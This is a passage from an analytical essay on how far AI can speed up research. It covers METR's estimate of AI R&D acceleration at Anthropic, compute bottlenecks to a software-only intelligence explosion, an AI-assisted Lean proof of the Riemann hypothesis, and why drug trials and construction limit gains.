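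For example, suppose φ is 0, spending on research stays constant, and *Z* is growing by 2 per cent a year. AI then makes research 2.25 times as fast, so growth jumps to 4.5 per cent. About 28 years later, *Z* is 2.25 times as high as when AI arrived, and growth has fallen back to 2 per cent.

Without AI, *Z* would have taken about 62 years to reach that level. The growth rate has returned to where it began, but researchers have still reached the goal 2.25 times as fast. With constant spending, this speedup applies to any fixed goal and any value of φ, because harder ideas slow research with and without AI in the same proportion. For example, a result that would have taken ten years takes about four and a half.

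## AI research as a test case

AI research should be one of the easiest fields for an AI system to speed up, because its experiments are computations. To test an idea about training language models, a researcher writes code, runs it on a cluster and looks at the score. An AI system can do all of this without a laboratory, a technician or a robot. It also avoids the delays of biology and medicine, where researchers may have to wait for organisms to grow or follow patients for ten years.

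The experiments still take chips and time. Suppose a company sets aside 10,000 chips for experiments, and a typical experiment uses 100 of them for a day, so the company can run 100 experiments a day. If its AI systems produce a thousand promising ideas a day, it can still test only 100 of them unless it gets more chips or finds a way to test ideas on fewer. Small tests also have limits, because a change that helps a small model may not help a big one. Reflection tested its changes to Beam at several sizes for this reason.

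### The software-only intelligence explosion

A software-only intelligence explosion is a self-reinforcing speed-up in which AI improves AI software while the amount of hardware stays fixed. *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it as several years of AI progress compressed into one by software advances alone. This is the version of I. J. Good's argument that depends least on the outside world, because nobody has to design a chip or build a factory.

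A better algorithm lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or cleverer ones. These researchers find further improvements, which let the chips run even more researchers. If each round of this loop brings a bigger gain than the last, progress accelerates until something stops it.

The main objection is that better software in the loop gives the company more researchers but no more chips to test their ideas on. Experiment compute, the compute that researchers use to test ideas rather than to train or serve the final model, would then become the bottleneck.

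### METR's assessment of Anthropic

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provides the most direct evidence of how strong the loop already is. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

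The published evidence rests mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen about 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions, for example about how task difficulty is distributed, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

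The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said a factor nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

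METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest of them. AI systems could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training on their own, so METR was mostly measuring how much AI helps human researchers.

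*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is the most relevant to the objection from experiment compute, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic also redacted most of the other evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help rival developers go faster.

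Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. METR had sole control of its conclusions, and it disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. Anthropic held a similar view. Its private central estimate in August was just below a factor of two, according to Brinsa, though it thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low. This agreement is weaker evidence than two independent studies would be, because METR and Anthropic looked at much of the same data.

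### How much faster the researchers must be

If the overall pace of AI progress doubles, the people and AI systems doing the research must have more than doubled their speed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

According to Cotra, AI models improve because companies train them with more compute and because researchers find better software methods. Since training compute did not grow any faster, better methods must account for the whole speed-up. If they had provided half of the earlier progress, researchers would now have to find them three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they had provided two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

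Finding better AI methods takes both researchers and experiments. Cotra assumes a Cobb–Douglas relationship that gives labour and experiment compute equal weight. Extra labour then always helps, but by less and less. If compute is fixed, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so doubling progress takes four times the labour.

Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so researchers have to keep getting faster to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months they would need about a tenfold speed-up, though she says it could be substantially more or less.

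A tenfold speed-up in this sense means that each researcher gets through ten days' thinking, reading, coding and talking in one day, which is a much larger gain than the help of nine assistants. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses the same standard in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. By his definition, a fourfold speed-up is as useful to a company as having all its technical employees do four hours' work in every hour, without tiring and without any help from AI.

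Greenblatt's own model gives labour slightly more weight than Cotra's:

software progress = *K* × (research labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

where *K* covers everything else. If labour rises tenfold and experiment compute stays the same, software progress becomes 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times as fast. Nearly two-thirds of the tenfold gain is lost because the researchers have no more chips to work with. If software had provided half of earlier progress, and training compute kept growing at its old rate, progress as a whole would then go about 2.3 times as fast. That is close to METR's estimate, before allowing for the ideas that researchers have already used up.

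Cotra notes that her figure fits well with reports from Anthropic's staff. In informal Slack polls, where people voted with emoji, they said the best internal model made them about twelve times faster on average. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. One reason to discount them is that the speedup can include work people previously considered less worthwhile. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to code. Someone who now runs dozens of these experiments would be far slower at the same work without AI, but because the experiments are less valuable, running them quickly adds less than the speedup suggests.

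An estimate based on the amount of code is more cautious. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, all the economic models Kwa tried imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. This result and the estimate of about twelve are both compatible with Cotra's figure of ten, but they don't establish it.

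In the subtitle of her post, Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. By Greenblatt's formula, with experiment compute fixed, each further doubling in the speed of software progress requires multiplying researchers' productivity by another 3.5. Better AI might provide that increase, but for the acceleration to compound, each doubling would have to improve the AI by more than enough to produce the next one.

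### How much came from extra chips

Cotra's calculation also assumes that Anthropic's experiment compute kept growing at its old rate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably grew faster. If AI triples what researchers can do, they have three times as many ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips.

Under Greenblatt's formula, when labour triples, it is best to triple experiment compute as well, provided that additional chips cost no more than the earlier ones. Software progress then also triples, because the formula's exponents add up to 1. Without the extra chips, researchers would have to become 7.4 times as productive to triple software progress. Anthropic's acceleration might therefore require a much smaller speed-up of its researchers than Cotra's tenfold figure.

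Tadepalli uses the exponents to attribute 55 per cent of the combined gain to AI's labour and 45 per cent to compute. If the two together explain the 80 per cent that METR attributes to AI, then AI itself explains 44 per cent of the acceleration and extra experiment compute 36 per cent, leaving 20 per cent unexplained.

METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can run many more experiments without making its final training runs grow faster. Some of METR's interviews also suggest this. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes one researcher as being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". METR foresaw no serious shortage of experiment compute in the coming year, but Tadepalli attributes this to Anthropic's ability to add more.

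The weakest part of this argument is its assumption about prices. To give researchers more chips, Anthropic has to buy them or take them from training and paying customers, and both probably become more expensive as it adds more. Higher costs would lead it to add fewer chips, so AI would account for more of the gain. According to Barlark, Tadepalli calculates that AI's share reaches 80 per cent only if the cost of extra compute rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling. In Greenblatt's formula, that would be 80 per cent of the gain from labour and compute together. Tadepalli thinks such a steep rise is unlikely, but nobody outside the company knows what it paid or how many chips it moved.

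The disagreement with METR may partly be about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic added chips only because AI had made them worth adding, METR could reasonably credit AI with the whole gain. But Tadepalli's division of the gain matters more for a software-only explosion, because a company with fixed hardware can move chips from customers to experiments only until it runs out of chips to move.

### Other explanations and another company

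Anthropic's speed-up may also have come from a change in how it trains its models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, compares Anthropic with OpenAI. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited this to AI doing research at the time, because AI agents weren't good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but a very similar one in late 2025, so nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic got the same benefit a year later.

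This explanation fits the public data at least as well as METR's does, and it also fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. It can't account for the evidence Anthropic redacted, which METR says supports a large role for AI in the current pace. Later data could help tell the explanations apart. If a new training method caused the change, progress should continue in a straight line at the faster rate, but if AI is speeding up its own development, the line should keep getting steeper.

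Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Its new Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to extra compute and organisational investment.

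A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, told an interviewer that AI helping to build its successors had been a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. This is hard to reconcile completely with the earlier statement, though both could be true if ideas were getting harder to find and AI supplied the extra effort needed to keep progress steady. The company may also have changed its assessment. Until it publishes figures to support the later statement, the steady index is the better evidence.

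DeepMind's report weakens the common inference that research must be speeding up if AI writes more of the code. If AI can write most of a company's code while progress continues at the old rate, the share it writes is a poor measure of the speed of research.

### Can better researchers make do with fewer experiments?

Whether the loop could continue on fixed hardware depends largely on how well thought can replace experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the companies responded as chips became cheaper relative to staff. A company that can easily replace one with the other should shift heavily towards whichever gets cheaper.

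By this measure, when wages rose by 1 per cent relative to the price of a FLOP, the companies' research compute per employee rose by about 2.6 per cent. This elasticity of substitution, 2.58, would make labour and compute good substitutes. AI researchers with a fixed number of chips could then keep making faster progress by choosing and designing their experiments better.

But researchers may need experiments nearly as large as the models they hope to improve. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis, counting experiments the size of a leading model instead of FLOPs. Leading models grew so quickly that a full-size experiment became more expensive even as chips got cheaper, and its price rose faster than wages. As that price rose, the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, so they probably couldn't do without it. This time the elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically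 indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that additional researchers achieve nothing without additional experiments.

The two estimates conflict because the price of compute fell by one measure and rose by the other, while the companies' behaviour was the same. The data aren't enough to determine which measure is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance, which makes the estimate near zero especially doubtful. The higher estimate is also uncertain, since it fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way.

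Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argued against the compute objection in a 2025 post, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* Among other arguments, he questions the ceilings on progress that economic models imply. With an elasticity of two-thirds and equal weights on labour and compute, even an unlimited number of researchers could speed up software progress only fourfold. Davidson finds this hard to believe because unlimited brilliant researchers could plan every experiment carefully, stop failures early, learn more from each result and find ways to run the same test with less compute.

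The next table applies the standard formula with equal weights, keeping experiment compute fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | None |

With ten times the labour, every elasticity from 0.5 to 2.58 gives a speed-up of between about 2 and 5 times. METR's estimate is far too uncertain to show which elasticity is right, so Anthropic's experience so far is little guide to what would happen with a thousand times the labour. It is evidence against an elasticity of zero, though, unless most of the acceleration came from extra chips.

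Davidson's argument is strongest against claims of a low ceiling. Researchers can get more out of an experiment, and a fixed elasticity estimated from the past decade doesn't account for untried methods. But his thought experiment relies on intuition about researchers unlike any who exist. Someone with the opposite intuition can reply that AI researchers have often been surprised by what happens at larger scale, and that however clever they were, they needed large training runs to find out.

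How fast AI research can go on a given set of chips depends heavily on whether small experiments can predict the results of large ones. If researchers can learn as much from a model a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this doesn't affect whether an intelligence explosion occurs. To affect that, the advantage would have to keep growing, with AI systems learning to predict from smaller and smaller tests. In *Auto-Research Arena*, the programs that AI systems had tuned in ten-minute runs lost their lead within an hour, although some other discoveries lasted. AI systems would have to become much better at predicting which discoveries will last before small experiments could replace large ones.

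### Whether the loop could sustain itself

An explosion requires the rate of progress to keep rising, so a faster rate alone isn't enough. Whitfill and Wu work out when that would happen if AI could fully replace human researchers while hardware stayed fixed. Their answer depends on φ, which measures how much past discoveries help or hinder later ones, and on λ, which is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work.

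If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion requires φ + λ > 1, and existing evidence does not settle whether this holds. With Greenblatt's exponents, the condition is φ + 0.55λ > 1, which is harder to meet. If the elasticity is below 1, research effort reaches a ceiling, so φ alone would have to exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu think such a high φ is implausible, because human researchers working at a constant rate would then have been enough to set off an explosion.

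A ceiling rules out endless acceleration, but it may be high. With an elasticity of 0.83, software progress could still become 32 times as fast if φ did not slow it down. This is why Davidson expected compute to matter mainly in the later stages of an explosion, by which time AI might already have changed a great deal.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), Tadepalli drops the assumption that AI can replace researchers completely and examines how quickly it is taking over their tasks. In his model, an explosion requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough that people don't become the bottleneck. AI must also become efficient fast enough that the fixed supply of chips isn't spread too thinly over a growing number of tasks.

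Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to estimate how quickly AI takes over tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work people still do. That would easily be fast enough if research consists of tasks like METR's, but many research tasks are harder to specify and check, so the real rate may be lower.

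Efficiency is much closer to its threshold. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and the loop needs a factor of at least 2 to sustain itself. This estimate is very uncertain. When he drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges, both requirements held in 49 per cent of draws. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

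Tadepalli warns against treating 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion. His model also counts only the chips that run AI researchers, not those that run their experiments. If experiment compute is a serious bottleneck, the true chance is lower than the model implies.

Other recent models simplify different parts of the problem. As Tadepalli describes it, a 2026 model by Cunningham and Shetty treats AI research as picking apples, where AI can reach only the apples below a certain height. The model assumes plenty of AI labour, so it can't represent a shortage of the chips needed to run that labour. Another, by Davidson and colleagues (2026), makes AI one sector in a feedback loop that covers the whole economy. It addresses a broader question, because a loop that includes chip factories can continue after the existing hardware is fully used, though it would have to wait for the factories.

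Ramez Naam is also sceptical more generally, based on history. In *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* (2014), he argued that self-improving superhuman intelligences already exist in the form of companies. Intel used the combined minds of tens of thousands of people and enormous computing power to design better chips, which then helped it design the next ones. Chips improved quickly for decades, but this never led to runaway self-improvement.

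Intel is good evidence that a feedback loop can coexist with steady progress. Each generation of chips was harder to design than the last, and the industry had to keep adding researchers to maintain its pace. Intel's chips helped design their successors by running simulations and checking layouts, but people did most of the thinking, and faster chips didn't speed those people up or add to their number. AI models are already taking over some of the thinking. If they take over nearly all of it, human researchers would no longer limit progress as they did at Intel, but the difficulty of finding new ideas and the supply of chips to test them on still would.

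## Mathematics, laboratory science and engineering compared

In most fields outside AI research, researchers are held up by waiting for cells to grow, patients to enrol, equipment to arrive and officials to grant approval, not by a shortage of chips. These waits seem to have mattered a lot in 2026, when mathematics moved faster than almost anyone had predicted and drug development saw nothing comparable. Premise 3 of the argument for fast progress, that better thinking makes science and engineering proportionally faster, implies that such waits should matter little.

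### Mathematics

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur.

An unreleased version of Claude had tried to prove it in the summer and failed. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), Claude did prove during the attempt that a larger share of the function's zeros obey the hypothesis than anyone had shown before. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged in August, three months before the proof, that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution.

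Other forecasts were no more accurate. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof in 2050. Forecasters with strong track records had given a 10 per cent chance that by the end of the year AI or anyone else would solve another of the Millennium problems, a short list with million-dollar prizes.

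Volunteers were able to check Alpöge's 17-million-line proof in about a day because he wrote it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes the procedure. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two separate tools confirmed that the final theorem matched the statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had already written in Lean's standard library. Several independently written programs then checked the logic, including two that have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof.

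Easy checking lets an AI system try a huge number of approaches and discard the failures without anyone having to read them. It also makes it easier to train a model on mathematics, because reinforcement learning needs a reliable score. This makes the record of 2026 harder to interpret. Mathematics may have sped up most because mathematicians seldom have to wait for anything except thought, or because AI systems are better at mathematics than at biology. The gap between the fields will last if the first explanation is right, but it should shrink as AI improves if the second is. Williams raises the second possibility, wondering whether the ability that solved the Riemann hypothesis extends far beyond mathematics and coding.

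People still had to do some of the work. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a report that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts, whereas most of the results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. No one yet understands the whole argument. Alpöge published no ordinary paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading one at a page a minute, eight hours a day, would take about 520 days. Scott Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years, so mathematicians who need the methods as well as the result may have to wait.

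### Theoretical physics

Theoretical physicists don't need a laboratory either, but AI has changed their field less. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists. Each had a definite answer that nobody could guess or look up, and a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked alone, with web search and the ability to write programs. It got 49 right at an average cost of about $2.30. It seemed at first to have missed several more, but in each case the specialist found a mistake in the original solution. Without web search, it got 46 right.

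Even so, Chandra and colleagues write that no autonomous agent has yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. They point out that before calculating anything, someone has to build a theory, ask a good question about it and put the question in a form that can be calculated. In their experience, agents are bad at dropping a problem that proves too hard and switching to an easier one that is just as interesting. When physicists ask agents for new problems, the agents tend to dwell on dull details. These are impressions, as Chandra and colleagues admit, and other physicists may have had better luck.

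The test couldn't have measured much of this. Its organisers advised contributors to publish important results instead of submitting them, and most problems extend a known result by known techniques. The near-perfect score is therefore strong evidence about one step of research. If that step took half of a physicist's time, doing it instantly would double their output.

*PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports lower scores from a second set of tests, which gave five models problems based on published papers. The models got between 49 and 68 per cent completely right when reproducing a paper's result, and between 19 and 74 per cent when the conditions differed from the paper's and they had no outside help. Tools raised the scores under changed conditions for four of the five models, but conceptual errors and gaps in the reasoning remained. Chandra and colleagues marked only final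 answers, so they would have missed faulty arguments behind correct numbers.

### What scientists report

*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, is the best study so far of AI's effect on science. It draws on about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised AI models, and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they spent most of this time on more research. In a 40-hour week, that means doing about 1.2 times as much work.

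Much of the extra work seems to pile up before the experiments. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 44 per cent of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage, such as experiments or data collection. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41 per cent.

These estimates are self-reported, and the researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted unusually keen users of AI. Fewer than half said their bottleneck had moved downstream. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that nearly a quarter named experiments or data collection as their constraint, rising to about a third in the physical sciences and engineering. The survey didn't measure the quality of the untested hypotheses, though Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study,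 suspects that many are worth testing.

Among scientists who save time with AI, 89 per cent spend more than a tenth of the time saved checking its output, and 46 per cent spend more than a quarter. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking has just over five left, unless the seven hours already allow for checking. Gamble points out that in physical fields, checking a result means doing the experiment. A biologist who wants to check a predicted protein function has to make the protein and test it, whereas a mathematician can check a proof by computer.

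OpenAI's data suggest another reason for the modest gains. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 academics and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. Of the scientists they surveyed, 98 per cent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. This is a forecast by people who had signed up for a ChatGPT plan, so it deserves less weight than the data on how they used it.

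Extra ideas can help even when a laboratory already has a backlog. Suppose it can test ten hypotheses a year and one in ten is right, so it makes one discovery a year. If AI triples its supply of equally good hypotheses, the laboratory still makes one discovery a year and leaves 20 more hypotheses untested. But if AI can also rank the 30 well enough that three of the top ten are right, the laboratory makes three discoveries with the same equipment. Codreanu is optimistic that AI can help choose which hypotheses to test. Better choices would partly make up for scarce experiments, though ten experiments still couldn't confirm more than ten hypotheses.

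### Developing a drug

People most often promise fast progress in medicine, where thinking takes up a small share of the time needed. Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, estimates that clinical trials take about seven years and cost more than $1 billion per drug. The other durations in the table are illustrative round numbers, since they vary widely between drugs.

| Stage | Years | What takes the time | What better thinking could do |
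|---|---|---|---|
| From a target (usually a protein involved in the disease) to a candidate drug | 5 | Making and testing compounds | Choose better targets and make far fewer compounds |
| Safety tests in cells and animals | 1 | The animals' biology, and rules on how long tests must last | Predict some failures in advance |
| Trials in people | 7 | Recruiting patients, waiting for results, satisfying regulators | Pick better drugs, patients and measurements |
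| Regulators' review | 1 | Officials' workload and rules | Prepare and check the documents faster |

The total is 14 years. If AI cut the first stage from five years to six months, the drug would arrive after nine and a half years, about 1.5 times as fast. Six months would be optimistic, because chemists would still have to make the compounds and biologists to test them. If the trials took one year and nothing else changed, the total would fall to eight years. With both changes, the total would be three and a half years, four times as fast.

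In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo quotes Amodei speculating in an interview that trials might take about a year once AI designs better drugs. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, had remarked that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Teslo considers Amodei's idea flawed because she thinks a lack of intelligence is rarely the most significant barrier.

There is some mathematics on Amodei's side. A standard rule for trials that compare a drug with a placebo is

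patients needed in each group ≈ 16 × (spread / benefit)²

Here the benefit is the average improvement the drug causes, and the spread is the standard deviation of patients' results. That number of patients gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting the benefit. If the benefit is a quarter of the spread, the trial needs 256 patients in each group, or 512 in all. A trial of a drug that works twice as well needs only 128 in all.

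At 20 new patients a month, recruitment would then take about 6 months instead of 26. But if doctors must follow the last patient for two years, the whole trial shrinks only from about 50 months to 30. Safety testing also limits how small a trial can be. However well the drug works, about 3,000 people must take it for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one person in a thousand.

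Better drug candidates would increase the number of new drugs more than they would speed up the development of each one. If one in ten drugs that enter trials succeeds, and AI raises that to one in two, the same number of trials would produce five times as many medicines, though each would still spend years in trials.

Better measurements can shorten the follow-up period in clinical trials. In the 1990s, American regulators began approving HIV drugs based on how much virus remained in patients' blood after about 24 weeks, instead of waiting to see who became ill or died. An AI that found similar early signs for Alzheimer's disease or heart failure could shorten trials by years. Researchers would first need long-term data to show that the early signs predict later outcomes, but old trials may already contain enough for some diseases.

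The COVID-19 vaccines show how far people can speed up the process without superintelligence. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Designing it instantly would have saved two days of the roughly eleven months between the genome's publication and authorisation.

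That is the best single example for the view that intelligence isn't the bottleneck, yet eleven months is a small fraction of 14 years. Companies overlapped stages that they normally run in sequence, and governments paid for manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The virus was spreading so quickly that the trials soon recorded enough infections to compare the groups. Vaccine makers could also draw on decades of earlier research. Trials for a slow disease such as Alzheimer's would take longer to show results, but money and permission to overlap stages would help with almost any drug.

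### Building a data centre or a chip factory

Engineering projects consist of many jobs that run side by side, so their length depends on the critical path, the longest chain of jobs that have to follow one another. Suppose a company plans a data centre. Design takes 4 months, construction 12 and installing the chips 3, for a total of 19. Meanwhile, the company waits 36 months for a grid connection. Testing then takes another month, so the project takes 37 months. An AI that did the design in a day would not shorten the project, because the company would still have to wait 36 months for the connection.

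Now suppose someone thinks of using gas turbines on the site, which would be ready in 15 months. The project then takes 20 months, and an instant design would cut it to 16. This one idea about the bottleneck saves 17 months, and until someone has it, doing everything else faster doesn't shorten the project.

xAI said that in 2024 it built the first part of its Colossus data centre in Memphis, with 100,000 Nvidia chips, in 122 days. It put the chips in an existing factory building and used mobile gas turbines until it had enough power from the grid. Local groups objected to the pollution. A more intelligent planner might find many such shortcuts, but some will be available only to a company willing to spend more or to go ahead despite local objections.

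There are fewer ways to speed up building a chip factory. The Taiwanese chip maker TSMC already knew how to make the chips when it began building its first Arizona factory in 2021, but volume production didn't start there until late 2024. Construction takes thousands of people, and only a handful of suppliers make the most advanced machines.

Improving a new chip manufacturing process is also slow, because a batch of advanced chips spends roughly three months in the factory. Engineers who needed eight rounds of changes, each based on the results of the last, would take two years. An AI that learned enough from each batch to finish in four rounds would save a year. Testing several changes in parallel would also help.

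### Automated laboratories

Robots could speed up laboratory work that people do by hand. A robot that worked at the same speed as a technician, but for all 168 hours of the week instead of 40, would do 4.2 times as much, and a laboratory could buy a hundred of them. For experiments that can run in parallel, this would remove much of the backlog that scientists now report. Robots would help less with a sequence of experiments on cells that need a day to divide, although they could start the next experiment overnight.

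James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University who builds AI systems for research, told Hall that automated laboratories so far mostly handle some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder. The laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive. Simulations could replace some experiments, but for large and complex systems the data to train them is scarce.

These are limits of current robots, and AI may help to overcome them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question that research agents raise for policymakers and funders.

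### Two reasons why science might stay slow

Teslo argues that medicine's real constraints are regulation and slow, laborious trials, and that billions spent on faster early research won't change them. Much of her evidence is historical. Her *Clinic-in-the-Loop* describes Eroom's law (Moore's law spelled backwards), which says that the cost of bringing a new drug to market doubles about every nine years after inflation. At that rate, the cost rises about a hundredfold in 60 years. Scientific tools improved enormously over the same period, so better science evidently didn't make drugs cheaper.

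It may still have stopped them from becoming even more expensive. Researchers had probably found many of the easier drugs already, and regulators had come to demand more evidence. Teslo notes that the decline in productivity seems to have eased in the last decade. She attributes this partly to genetics, which helps researchers predict which drugs will work, and partly to a shift towards cancer and rare diseases, where approval is often easier. The help from genetics is a gain from better knowledge, and optimists about AI expect more such gains.

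Her other examples are more direct. Doctors treated an infant known as baby KJ with a gene-editing therapy made for him alone. They know how to do the same for other children, but can't easily do so because manufacturing is so expensive, partly because of regulation. In China, which Teslo presents as a natural experiment in faster trials, biotech companies' share of large Western drug companies' licensing deals rose from zero to more than half in about ten years. China also trained many scientists and invested heavily in that time, so the rise can't be due to faster trials alone.

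Teslo was not convinced when someone from an AI company told her that none of this would matter because AGI would soon be persuasive enough to get the rules changed. She compares the problem to housing, where people have long had the technology to build more but lack the political will. Models may already beat professional debaters in tests, but a debate has a judge who has agreed to pick a winner, while a legislature can postpone its decision.

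Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *Could AI slow science?*, worry that AI could lead to more papers, with more errors in them, and fewer breakthroughs, because universities reward scientists for publishing a lot and AI makes publishing easier. They point to what they call the production-progress paradox, in which the numbers of papers and researchers have grown exponentially while real progress seems to have stagnated. But if progress has stagnated only because the remaining discoveries are harder, extra effort from AI should help, whatever universities reward.

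There is some evidence that AI draws scientists towards safer topics. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a language model to identify research that relied on AI. They found that AI use was associated with greater impact for scientists but a narrower focus for science as a whole. James Evans, who worked on the study, told the radio station WKMS (2026) that science was narrowing around what the tools could do. The study looked back at existing research, so it can't establish that AI was the cause. In the Google survey, about half the scientists said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, yet most also reported broader and more ambitious research agendas.

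If Amodei is right, trials of AI-designed drugs will become much shorter even where the rules stay the same, whereas if Teslo is right, they will become shorter mainly in countries that change the rules. Trial lengths could then differ greatly between two countries with the same AI. Teslo's argument doesn't rule out fast progress in mathematics, which has no trials. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument does apply to fields without trials, because scientists in any field can publish many papers that lead nowhere.

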